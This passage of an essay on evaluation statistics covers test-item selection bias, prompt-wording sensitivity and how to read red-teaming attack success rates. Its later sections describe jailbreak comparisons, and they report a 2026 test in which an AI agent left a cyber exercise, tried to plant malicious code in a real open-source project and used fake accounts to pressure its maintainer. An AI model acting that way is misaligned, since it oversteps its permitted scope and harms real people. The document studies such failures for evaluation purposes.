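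All these methods can estimate the average over an existing bank of inputs. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) argue in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that this average is a natural target for benchmarks and audits, where the evaluator often builds the test set in advance and treats it as the population of interest. Wu and colleagues choose the same target because curated benchmarks often include adversarial and unusual cases and may not represent what users ask.

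### Picking items that favor a hypothesis

A researcher who writes test items usually has a result in mind and some idea of which items will produce it. Treating the items as random, as Clark recommended, does not correct for this. Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips (2022), in *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, explain that selecting favorable items biases the average and also makes the items look more alike than they are, so the interval around the average is too narrow. If the researcher samples only from the favorable half of the items, their variance falls to about a third.

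That figure assumes that effects follow a normal distribution across items. Let the mean be μ and the standard deviation σ, so that the effect on an item is μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. In the favorable half, Z is positive and has the same distribution as |Z|, the size of a standard normal variable without its sign. The mean of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The mean of its square is 1, because squaring removes the sign anyway. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

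1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

The favorable half therefore has an average effect of μ + 0.80σ, a variance of 0.36σ² and a standard deviation of 0.60σ.

Suppose a new prompt has no effect on average, but its effects on individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. If someone tests it on 16 questions from the favorable half and measures each effect exactly, they will typically find a gain of about 16 points, with a standard error of 3.0. A random draw of 16 questions would give a result near zero, with a standard error of 5.0. An analysis that treats the favorable questions as a random draw would therefore put the average effect more than five standard errors from zero, when it is actually zero.

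A less extreme preference is enough to mislead. If three quarters of the questions come from the favorable half, the expected gain is 8 points, and the variance is still 84% of its true value. A test with 50 such questions would usually find a significant effect that does not exist in the population. The low variance would not reveal the selection, because nobody knows the true variance.

How much the variance falls depends on how the effects are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a range, the favorable half has a quarter of the variance of the full set. In the earlier example with 16 prompts, where half gained 30 points and the rest lost 10, the favorable half has no variance because every prompt in it gained 30 points.

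An experiment published in 2012 tested whether people select items this way. Two researchers randomly assigned Yale undergraduates one of two opposed hypotheses about how people think about the minds of groups, such as companies. The hypotheses differed on how natural it sounds to say that a group has an intention or a belief, compared with saying that it has a feeling. Each student wrote sentences of both kinds to test their hypothesis, and people online rated how natural the sentences sounded.

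The ratings tended to favor whichever hypothesis had been given to the student who wrote the sentences. The students never met the raters, so the bias must have come from the sentences and not from the students' tone or manner. Because the researchers assigned the hypotheses at random, the result is good evidence that the assigned hypothesis caused the bias. It does not show that the students cheated or even knew they were introducing a bias. It also does not show how large the bias would be among professionals, who may be more careful but also have more at stake.

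### Matched lists of words

Researchers often try to keep their choices fair by matching. To find out whether common words are easier to hear than rare ones, a psychologist might choose 50 common and 50 rare words that are alike in other respects. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, examined how much freedom matching leaves the researcher in choosing words. In their data, 94 people had tried to identify 1,081 one-syllable words through background noise, with about 30 people hearing each word.

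They looked at three properties of a word: how common it is, how many similar-sounding "competitors" it has, and how many of those competitors also sound like each other (the *clustering coefficient*). For example, *bar*, *core* and *care* are competitors of *car*, and *core* and *care* are competitors of each other. For each property, they searched for the two lists of 50 words that would make its effect look as positive as possible, then for the two that would make it look as negative as possible. They found strong effects in both directions every time, even though the lists were closely matched on the properties they controlled for.

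The search used the recognition results, which an honest experimenter would not have when choosing the words. It therefore shows what results are possible with matched lists, not what earlier researchers did. For a fairer test, Liben-Nowell and colleagues had a computer choose matched lists at random 5,000 times for each property, without using the results. In the full set of words, the first two properties affect recognition and the third has no detectable effect.

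| Property | Random matched lists with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | 72.6% |
| Number of competitors | 53.8% |
| Clustering coefficient | 2.1% |

Earlier studies with matched lists had reported that words with a high clustering coefficient are harder to recognize. Only 105 of the 5,000 random lists showed a significant effect of this property, and 64 of those effects were in the opposite direction. Random matching did not produce many false alarms, but it often missed real effects. One reason is that comparing a high list with a low list discards information about each word's exact value. A regression on the same words, using the exact values, missed real effects a third to a half as often.

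Liben-Nowell and colleagues recommend drawing more items at random and adjusting for the other properties in the analysis. For example, to study whether a model refuses long requests more often than short ones, an evaluator could draw requests of all lengths at random from a log and adjust for topic, instead of assembling matched lists by hand.

### What hand-picked inputs can support

Some conclusions do not require representative test inputs. If a model reveals a password on even one input, that proves it can reveal a password. The average over the fixed set of inputs may also be all that matters, for example when the inputs are the ten commands that would do the most damage in a power station.

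Knowing the direction of the selection can also be enough for a one-sided conclusion. In the example with the log, the raw failure rate of 15.5% was too high because the test contained too many difficult prompts. Even without knowing the true share of difficult prompts, the evaluator could say that the failure rate in use is probably no higher than about 15.5%, plus a margin for sampling error, as long as difficult prompts make up no more than half of use. Similarly, if a model rarely fails on inputs that should be unusually hard, that is evidence of a low failure rate in use. This argument depends on the evaluator being right about which inputs are hard for the model, and it can't show that failures are common.

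For claims about an average, the best protection is to keep the evaluator's expectations from influencing the choice of items. One way is to have people write the items without knowing the hypothesis. For example, the evaluator can ask them to write 50 requests for help with a spreadsheet without telling them that the new model is expected to do better on long requests. This removes the bias toward the hypothesis, but the requests may still differ from those of real users because the writers have their own habits.

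Two teams with opposed expectations can also write separate sets of items under the same instructions. If the team that expects an improvement finds a gain of 16 points and the other team finds a loss of 16, the result depends on the choice of items. If they find gains of 12 and 5 points, the direction of the effect doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the items, although its size might. Averaging the two results would give the population average only by luck, since one team may be better at finding favorable items.

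Sampling from real records goes further because it restores known selection probabilities. The evaluator can still draw rare or dangerous cases more often and weight the results afterward. But a new product has no records, and an old log contains only what people asked the system they had at the time. Evaluators also tend to remove prompts that are private, ambiguous or hard to grade, and each removal is another choice based on judgment. They should set the removal rules before looking at the model's answers and report how many prompts they removed.

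## Should a capability score use the best prompt wording or the average one?

After choosing the tasks, an evaluator still has to choose how to word the prompts. An arithmetic problem can follow "Solve this problem", "Think step by step" or no instruction, and a model may solve it with one wording and fail with another. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to average over wordings as well as over tasks. Weighting the tasks to correct for their deliberate selection does not correct for the choice of wordings.

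Let s(x, v) be the model's expected score on task x with wording v, and let S(v) be the average of s(x, v) over the tasks. The evaluator has one score per wording and must decide how to combine them. The percentages in this invented example are true accuracies over the target distribution of tasks.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
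| Model B | 66 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 |

Model A is ahead by 14 points on the best wording, and model B is ahead by 5 points on average. The best-wording score indicates what someone can get a model to do after looking for a good prompt. This is useful to a company that will build a product around one template, and to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with something dangerous. The average indicates what a typical user gets, provided the wordings are weighted to match how users write.

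A test with a single wording could put either model ahead, so it supports neither claim without a further argument. The argument may be that the product will use exactly this wording, or that a small trial found little difference between wordings.

"Best" here means the single wording that scores highest on the whole test. Picking the best wording separately for each question would give a higher score, closer to what adversarial tests measure when they allow repeated attempts.

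### The proposals of 2024

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many wordings of each task. Most benchmarks at the time had one official wording per task. A language model rewrote the instructions and people removed the faulty versions, which left about 240 wordings per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. Tiny changes in wording had large effects on scores. For example, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

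They proposed these measures for a set of M wordings:

MaxP = the highest S(v)

AvgP = (1/M) × the sum of S(v)

CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

MaxP, the score with the best prompt, is for developers who will build one application and can choose its template. AvgP, the average score across prompts, is for companies reporting how a new model performs. CPS, the *combined performance score*, is for choosing a model that must be both capable and consistent, such as one behind a general chatbot. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses all three. On a rhyming task, the model Falcon 7B had a MaxP of 74% and an AvgP of 17%, which makes its CPS 32%.

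The CPS is hard to defend as a measure of capability because it can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model averages 40% over 100 wordings and scores 70% on its best one. Its CPS is 0.70 × (1 − 0.30) = 49%. If the score on the best wording rises to 90% and the other 99 stay the same, the average rises to 40.2% but the CPS falls to 45%. MaxP and AvgP each estimate something a reader might want to know, and reporting both is more informative than combining them into one score.

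Mizrahi and colleagues also compared the official wordings with the rewrites on four OpenAI models. The official wording scored higher than the estimated average of the rewrites in 72.5% of cases. Official wordings are therefore unrepresentative of the ways people might phrase a task, and a score based on one may be too high even as an estimate of performance in average use.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed reporting the whole distribution of scores across prompt wordings. They suggested reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no prompt-writing experience might get.

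These readings of the quantiles hold only if the pool of wordings resembles what users write. Polo and colleagues used a pool of machine-generated templates, and they leave open how to choose a pool. A real novice might omit a detail that every template contains, and would then do worse than Q(0.05). An expert might write a better prompt than any in the pool. Evaluators therefore need to specify a target distribution for wordings, as they do for tasks.

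Running every question with every wording would take many runs, so their method, PromptEval, runs a small part of the grid and predicts the rest. It splits the log-odds of a right answer as NIST's mixed models do, but uses a number for the wording instead of one for the AI model's ability. PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores over 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with about as many runs as two ordinary evaluations.

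The full MMLU results for 15 open models show why the number of questions matters. Within a subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates typically differed by around 10 points. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the spread was much smaller, and Llama 3 70B came first with every template. Most of the templates' advantages were evidently specific to a subject, or to a few of its roughly 250 questions, and cancelled out over the whole test.

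### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

A model can answer correctly in a form that the grading program doesn't recognize. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how often this makes a model look sensitive to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and graded the results in two ways. The first used the usual automatic methods, which look for an answer in a fixed format or, on multiple-choice tests, compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The second let the model write an answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one.

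On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every template, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On a mathematics benchmark where the automatic grader already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result.

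This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated the effect of wording on average scores. On the multiple-choice tests, however, the comparison changed the task as well as the grading, since writing an answer is different from assigning probabilities to options. Results on single questions were also less stable than the averages. When people graded answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions were answered correctly with all 12 templates or incorrectly with all 12. In the experiment with polite and bossy prompts, large differences on individual questions also mostly cancelled out in the average.

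One badly designed wording can also account for most of the variance in a study's accuracy estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a test of three models on 200 MMLU questions with four wordings. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers exceeded the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it did not ask for the same answer format.

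### What newer models show

Any estimate of sensitivity thus depends on which changes count as a new wording of the same task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) show this in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* with 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each 100 times, and an automatic system rated the ideas for originality. The table breaks down the variance.

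| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The rest comes from prompts that suit some models better than others.

The 36% comes mostly from prompts that asked for something different, such as one telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, rather than from changes in phrasing. Four of the ten prompts were minor variants of the basic one, with synonyms, a different order, a formatting rule or spelling mistakes, and their originality scores were about the same as the basic prompt's. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. These results come from one creative task, and the shares could be very different for mathematics or code.

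In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each category of change, they took the largest drop in score on each benchmark and averaged these drops. For paraphrases, this average was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. For typos, missing words and odd spacing, it was 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Chance makes these figures somewhat too large because they use the worst of several measured drops. The researchers also ran each version only once, so they treat their estimate of the share of variance due to wording as an upper bound.

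*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested what models choose to protect in a dilemma, which is a matter of behavior rather than capability. A language model rephrased 262 prompts, and the new wording did not reliably shift the choices of four models.

These results suggest that a careful paraphrase now changes a strong model's average score by a few points at most, provided the grading is sound. A few points can still reorder a leaderboard, and messy real-world typing lowers scores by more. An evaluator who wants the average score for typical users should therefore include prompts with mistakes, not just fluent rewrites by another model.

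Searching for the best prompt also changes scores more than paraphrasing does. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the fixed prompts of HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite, with four alternatives on seven benchmarks. The best prompting method for each model added about 6 points on average, and the ranking of the six models changed on five benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, and programs that searched for better instructions and examples added almost nothing more. OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only model that already reasoned before answering, gained just 2.3 points. Most leading models now reason by default, so asking for reasoning probably raises scores less than it did.

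### Uncertainty from both layers

If the wordings are a sample from a wider population, they add their own uncertainty. Messing gives a formula with many terms, of which the most important are these. With N tasks, M wordings, and one run of every task with every wording,

variance = B_task/N + B_word/M + R/(N × M)

B_task is the variance of difficulty between tasks, and B_word is the variance of S(v) between wordings. R is everything else, including the effect of wordings that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding tasks does not reduce the middle term.

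Suppose accuracy is near 70% and wordings differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. In squared percentage points, B_task is 1,600, B_word is 4 and R is 500. With one wording and 1,000 questions, the standard error for the average over wordings is √(1.6 + 4 + 0.5) = 2.5 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to 2.1. Dividing the original 1,000 questions at random among ten wordings reduces the standard error to √(1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 1.6, with no extra runs. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar design for the OpenAI models, drawing a random wording for each question.

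The B_word term disappears if the claim is only about the wordings in the test. An evaluator can treat one layer as fixed and generalize over the other, as long as they state in the report which is which.

For agents, Messing counts the *harness*, the software that supplies the instructions and tools, as part of the wording. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the published intervals account only for variation between reruns, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Intervals that also account for new tasks and other harnesses overlap for all 16 pairs.

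### Why the best observed score is too high

The average observed score is an unbiased estimate of the average expected score across the wordings tested. But the highest observed score usually overestimates the expected score of the wording that achieved it, because it reflects good luck as well as a good wording.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings that all have a true accuracy of 70%, each on its own 100 random questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the expected best score is

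70 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 78.6%

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 78.3%. The evaluator seems to have found a wording that adds more than 8 points, although all 20 wordings are equally good. The usual confidence interval does not reveal the problem, because around a score of 78.6% it runs from 70.6% to 86.6% and just excludes the true score.

The next table gives the expected excess in points for other numbers of wordings and questions.

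| Wordings tried | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

Using the same 100 questions for every wording reduces the bias. An easy batch of questions then raises all 20 scores together, so only error specific to one wording can help that wording win. In the two-layer example, task difficulty accounts for about three quarters of the variance. The remaining quarter has half the standard deviation, 2.3 points instead of 4.6, so the expected excess falls from 8.6 points to about 4.3. If every wording got the same questions right, there would be no excess. The score could still be wrong because the batch was easy or hard, but it would be too low as often as too high.

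In practice, some wordings are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026) model this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose the 20 wordings have true accuracies that average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each is again tested on its own 100 questions. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.6²) = 5.5 points, and the expected best score is about 80.2%. True differences make up 30% of the variance, so only 30% of the winner's 10.2-point lead is real, and its true accuracy is about 73.1% on average. The search was worthwhile, but the winner's observed score is about 7 points too high.

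Testing the chosen wording on fresh questions removes the bias. Luck on the old questions doesn't affect the score on the new ones, so the wording's expected score is its true accuracy, which is 70% in the first example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this precaution is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the questions during the search. The bias comes from using the same data to choose the wording and to report its score. An evaluator who dislikes the fresh result and tries another wording therefore needs new questions again.

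Hu and Tang studied programs in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a version if it scores better. They measured how far the final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions. The gap was 13 to 20 points when the program reused 16 questions throughout and 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions made the reported gain correct on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

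*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller excess, 1 to 3 points on average, for the best of a shortlist of prompts on mathematics and law questions. This excess is not all luck, because it also includes any real advantage the best prompt has over the others. The reference value it is measured against comes from choosing among the shortlisted prompts almost at random, with a prompt that scores 10 points higher being only about 11% more likely to be chosen.

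"The best wording" can mean the particular prompt that won a search, or whatever prompt the same search would find if run again with other questions. A company that has already picked its prompt needs the accuracy of that prompt. Someone who wants to know what other people could get out of the model needs the expected result of a search, and has to say how long the search is. A longer search might find a better prompt, so the winning prompt's score on fresh questions is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the accuracy the model can reach.

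## What does a failure rate over adversarial prompts measure?

Safety testers often search for prompts on which a model fails, a practice they call *red teaming*, and many report the result as a failure rate. That rate depends on the tester as well as the model. A skilled tester with a month to search will find more failures in the same model than a beginner with an afternoon.

Suppose a team picks 100 harmful requests, spends a week trying to get a model to comply with them, and succeeds with 40. One clear success is enough to prove that the failure exists. The 40% rate measures how often this team can get this model to answer such requests, given a week. It isn't evidence that ordinary users get harmful answers 40% of the time, or even 1%, because they don't write prompts the way the team did. Reweighting the results to match ordinary use can't fix this, since nobody knows how likely the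 team was to write any given prompt.

Companies sometimes make the same distinction when they publish their own models' failures. OpenAI released reports on six incidents in which its models did things nobody intended. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave. Such reports can prove only that these failures are possible.

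### What an attack success rate estimates

The share of adversarial prompts that work is a poor statistic even for describing a search, because a team can raise it by sending near copies of a prompt that has already worked. Testers therefore usually count harmful goals instead of prompts. A goal is typically a plain request, such as a request for help with a phishing website, and the tester may make hundreds of attempts at it. The *attack success rate* is the share of these goals for which a grader judged that adversarial prompting had produced the unwanted behavior.

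Chouldechova and colleagues, whose two imaginary jailbreaks appeared earlier, treat this rate as an estimate of a population quantity that they call the attack success probability. To define it, the tester has to specify:

- a distribution of goals
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge and the model's settings
- a success criterion, which says exactly which outputs count as the unwanted behavior
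- a rule for combining many attempts at one goal into a single verdict

Changing any of these changes the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new drug might look better only because its patients had less time to die.

When the searcher and the budget are fixed, the attack success probability is an average over a population of goals. If the team in the example drew its 100 goals at random from a stated list, its 40% success rate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. The result then extends to the other goals on the list, but not to other teams, because only one team took part.

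### One attempt or many

The rule for combining attempts can matter more than anything else. Suppose that two models both fail on 2% of single attempts. The inconsistent model has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, each time someone sends it. The consistent model always fails on 2% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A tester now sends each prompt K times and counts it as a failure if any attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of failure on one attempt at a given prompt, and attempts are independent, then

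failure rate after K attempts = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table includes a model between these extremes.

| Chance of failure on one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 4% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% on 2% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

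Once a model has failed on a prompt, more attempts at it can't raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, so that share grows fastest when failures are spread evenly across prompts. A model that fails on 2% of single attempts will fail at least once on between 2% and 87% of prompts after 100 attempts at each, depending on how its failures are spread.

The ranking of two models can also reverse with more attempts. If the consistent model failed on 3% of prompts instead of 2%, it would look worse than the inconsistent one after one attempt, but better after two and far better after 100.

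The right number of attempts depends on the threat. If a company blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, the ten-attempt column is the most relevant, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. Counting any success assumes that the attacker can recognize it. Someone who wants a stolen password can try each candidate, but someone who asks for a dangerous chemical procedure and gets 99 wrong answers and one right answer may not know which one is right.

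Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of rate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their new jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the older method got one final answer for each request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the grader to judge. In Chouldechova and colleagues' own experiments, picking an answer this way gave only slightly lower rates than counting any success, so the comparison was in effect between one attempt and the best of 392.

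With that many attempts, even a very weak method will score well. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. If the chance were the same for every request, 0.56% per attempt would produce a rate of 0.89. The new method was probably much stronger than that, but the published figures do not show that it was better than the old one. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

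Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the new method's experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with the original 100 requests. They collected 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings that control how random the answers are, such as temperature. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for any success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. The successes spread over more requests while the average hardly changed, as in moving from the bottom row of the table toward the top.

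This result contradicts part of the original paper's explanation, that some settings make the model more vulnerable on a single attempt. Most of the apparent gain came from combining varied answers with many attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a larger study, in which Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, had one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the larger study, the best method had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a 5-point gap is weak evidence that even the best method added much to plain repetition.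 Chouldechova and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone reporting any-success rates for a new method first show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

### Harmless goals and unreliable graders

An attack success rate can also be wrong because the requests are not really harmful. The list from Chu and colleagues has 160 requests that are meant to break AI companies' rules, but one of them asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the plain requests on the first attempt, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. A high success rate in that category is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

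The grader, often another language model, makes mistakes too. If a is the true success rate for single attempts, h is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected observed rate is

h × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from the paper, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly. If h and f are 76% and 16% for one system and 90% and 30% for the other, the observed rates are 46% and 60%. A fair comparison therefore requires the grader to make each kind of mistake equally often on both systems, not just to be equally accurate on both.

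Real graders can disagree enough to reverse a ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a simple rule-based grader scored a jailbreak as successful on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a grader based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Grading errors inflate the observed success rate much more when a tester attempts each goal many times and counts it as achieved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful. The observed rate is 1% with one attempt per goal and, if the errors are independent, 63% with 100 attempts. A tester who makes repeated attempts therefore needs a far more accurate grader than one who makes a single attempt, or has to check the apparent successes by hand.

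### When the worst case matters more than the average

If an adversary chooses the input, how often ordinary users would send it doesn't matter. A bank does not judge a vault by the share of passers-by who could open it. A prompt that almost nobody would write by accident can do great harm once an attacker has found it and posted it online. For this kind of threat, the relevant quantity is the highest expected failure rate on any input the adversary could choose:

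worst case = maximum of s(x) over the allowed inputs

where s(x) is now the chance of failure on a single attempt. The inconsistent model has a worst case of 2%, and the consistent model has a worst case of 100%, although both have an average of 2%. This reverses their order after 100 attempts per prompt, because the two measures describe different attackers. Someone who wants an answer to one particular harmful request will do better against the inconsistent model, since persistence nearly always pays. Someone who would be satisfied with any harmful answer can look for one of the consistent model's weak prompts and then use it, or sell it, with certain success.

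A search can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it found, but not that nothing worse exists. If a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and sees no failures, the average failure rate over real use is probably below 0.3%, but some prompt outside the sample may still fail every time. Similarly, if a red team tries 100 goals drawn at random from a list and achieves none, it would probably achieve fewer than 3% of the full list with the same methods and budget, though a better team might achieve half.

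In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed cases of sabotage by AI models, but they named the range of scenarios they had covered as a limitation. A model that behaves well in every tested scenario may not do so in an untested one. Results can also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the company Irregular reported that AI agents succeed more often at cyber tasks when evaluators give them more computation. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way of producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. A report that testers failed to break a system therefore describes the results of the searches available at the time.

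An evaluator can put an upper limit on the worst case only by testing every allowed input, which is feasible only for a short list, or by mathematical proof. Requiring that a model never fail, however long someone searches, can also be useless for comparing models, because if every prompt has even a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer, every model fails given enough attempts. A more useful claim specifies the attacker, for example that a professional red team with access to the model's public interface achieved 3 of 100 goals with up to 1,000 attempts at each. Another team can check this claim, though it is weaker than a guarantee.

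### Scenarios tested because something went wrong

Evaluators also select scenarios after a failure to find out what caused it. In July 2026, UK AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code.

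*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. The article rightly warns against reading these counts as rates, because UK AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The actions are also not independent, since a single agent took most of them.

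Whole runs are a better unit. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, Wilson interval 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate applies to complete runs of this exercise under conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

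UK AISI then replayed the most serious run, as it explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), with technical details in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, an agent periodically continues from a summary that replaces its earlier work. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They had the model resume its task in a simulation without internet access, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, and chose the clarifications at random when they used fewer than 16.

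With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, the number of runs with an attack fell from 25 out of 25 to 3.

These are fairly precise per-input results for one input. The Wilson intervals are 87% to 100% without the prohibition and 4% to 30% with it, so the prohibition clearly made a large difference at this point in this run. The 3 remaining attacks also prove that an explicit prohibition in the summary does not always work. The researchers note that such instructions would more often come in the system prompt or from the user, where they might have a different effect.

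The replay cannot establish the average effect of clarifications or prohibitions in other scenarios. Like Qiu's tests on a single code repository, it contains no information about how results vary between scenarios, and more replays from the same moment would add none.

The choice of moment may also have hidden an effect of the clarifications. Mythos 5 was about to attack and did so almost every time, so small changes in its inclination to attack would have been hard to detect. The same clarifications might lower the rate considerably in a scenario where it attacked half the time.

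A replay rate measures how often runs go wrong from a chosen starting point, so it also differs from the rate for complete runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from a particular point in the run. To estimate the rate for complete runs, an evaluator would have to multiply this figure by the chance of reaching such a point, then add the rate of attacks that begin in other ways. If one run in 43 reached such a point, for example, the 83% rate would add only about 2 percentage points to the rate for complete runs.

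Comparisons between models are even more vulnerable to this kind of selection. Three other models started the attack in between 0% and 13% of Anthropic's replays, but the scenario was chosen because Mythos 5 had failed in it. Suppose two models each fail every time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, but in different scenarios. If an evaluator picks a scenario because the first model failed in it, replays will show a failure rate of 100% for the first model and probably 0% for the second. Replaying the scenario many times averages out the randomness in the models' answers, but doesn't remove the bias from choosing a scenario where one model was known to fail. A fairer test would take scenarios from both models' failures or use new ones.

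Järviniemi and colleagues did the latter. They used an automated pipeline to write 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the agent had already failed several times to reach its assigned target. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
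| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

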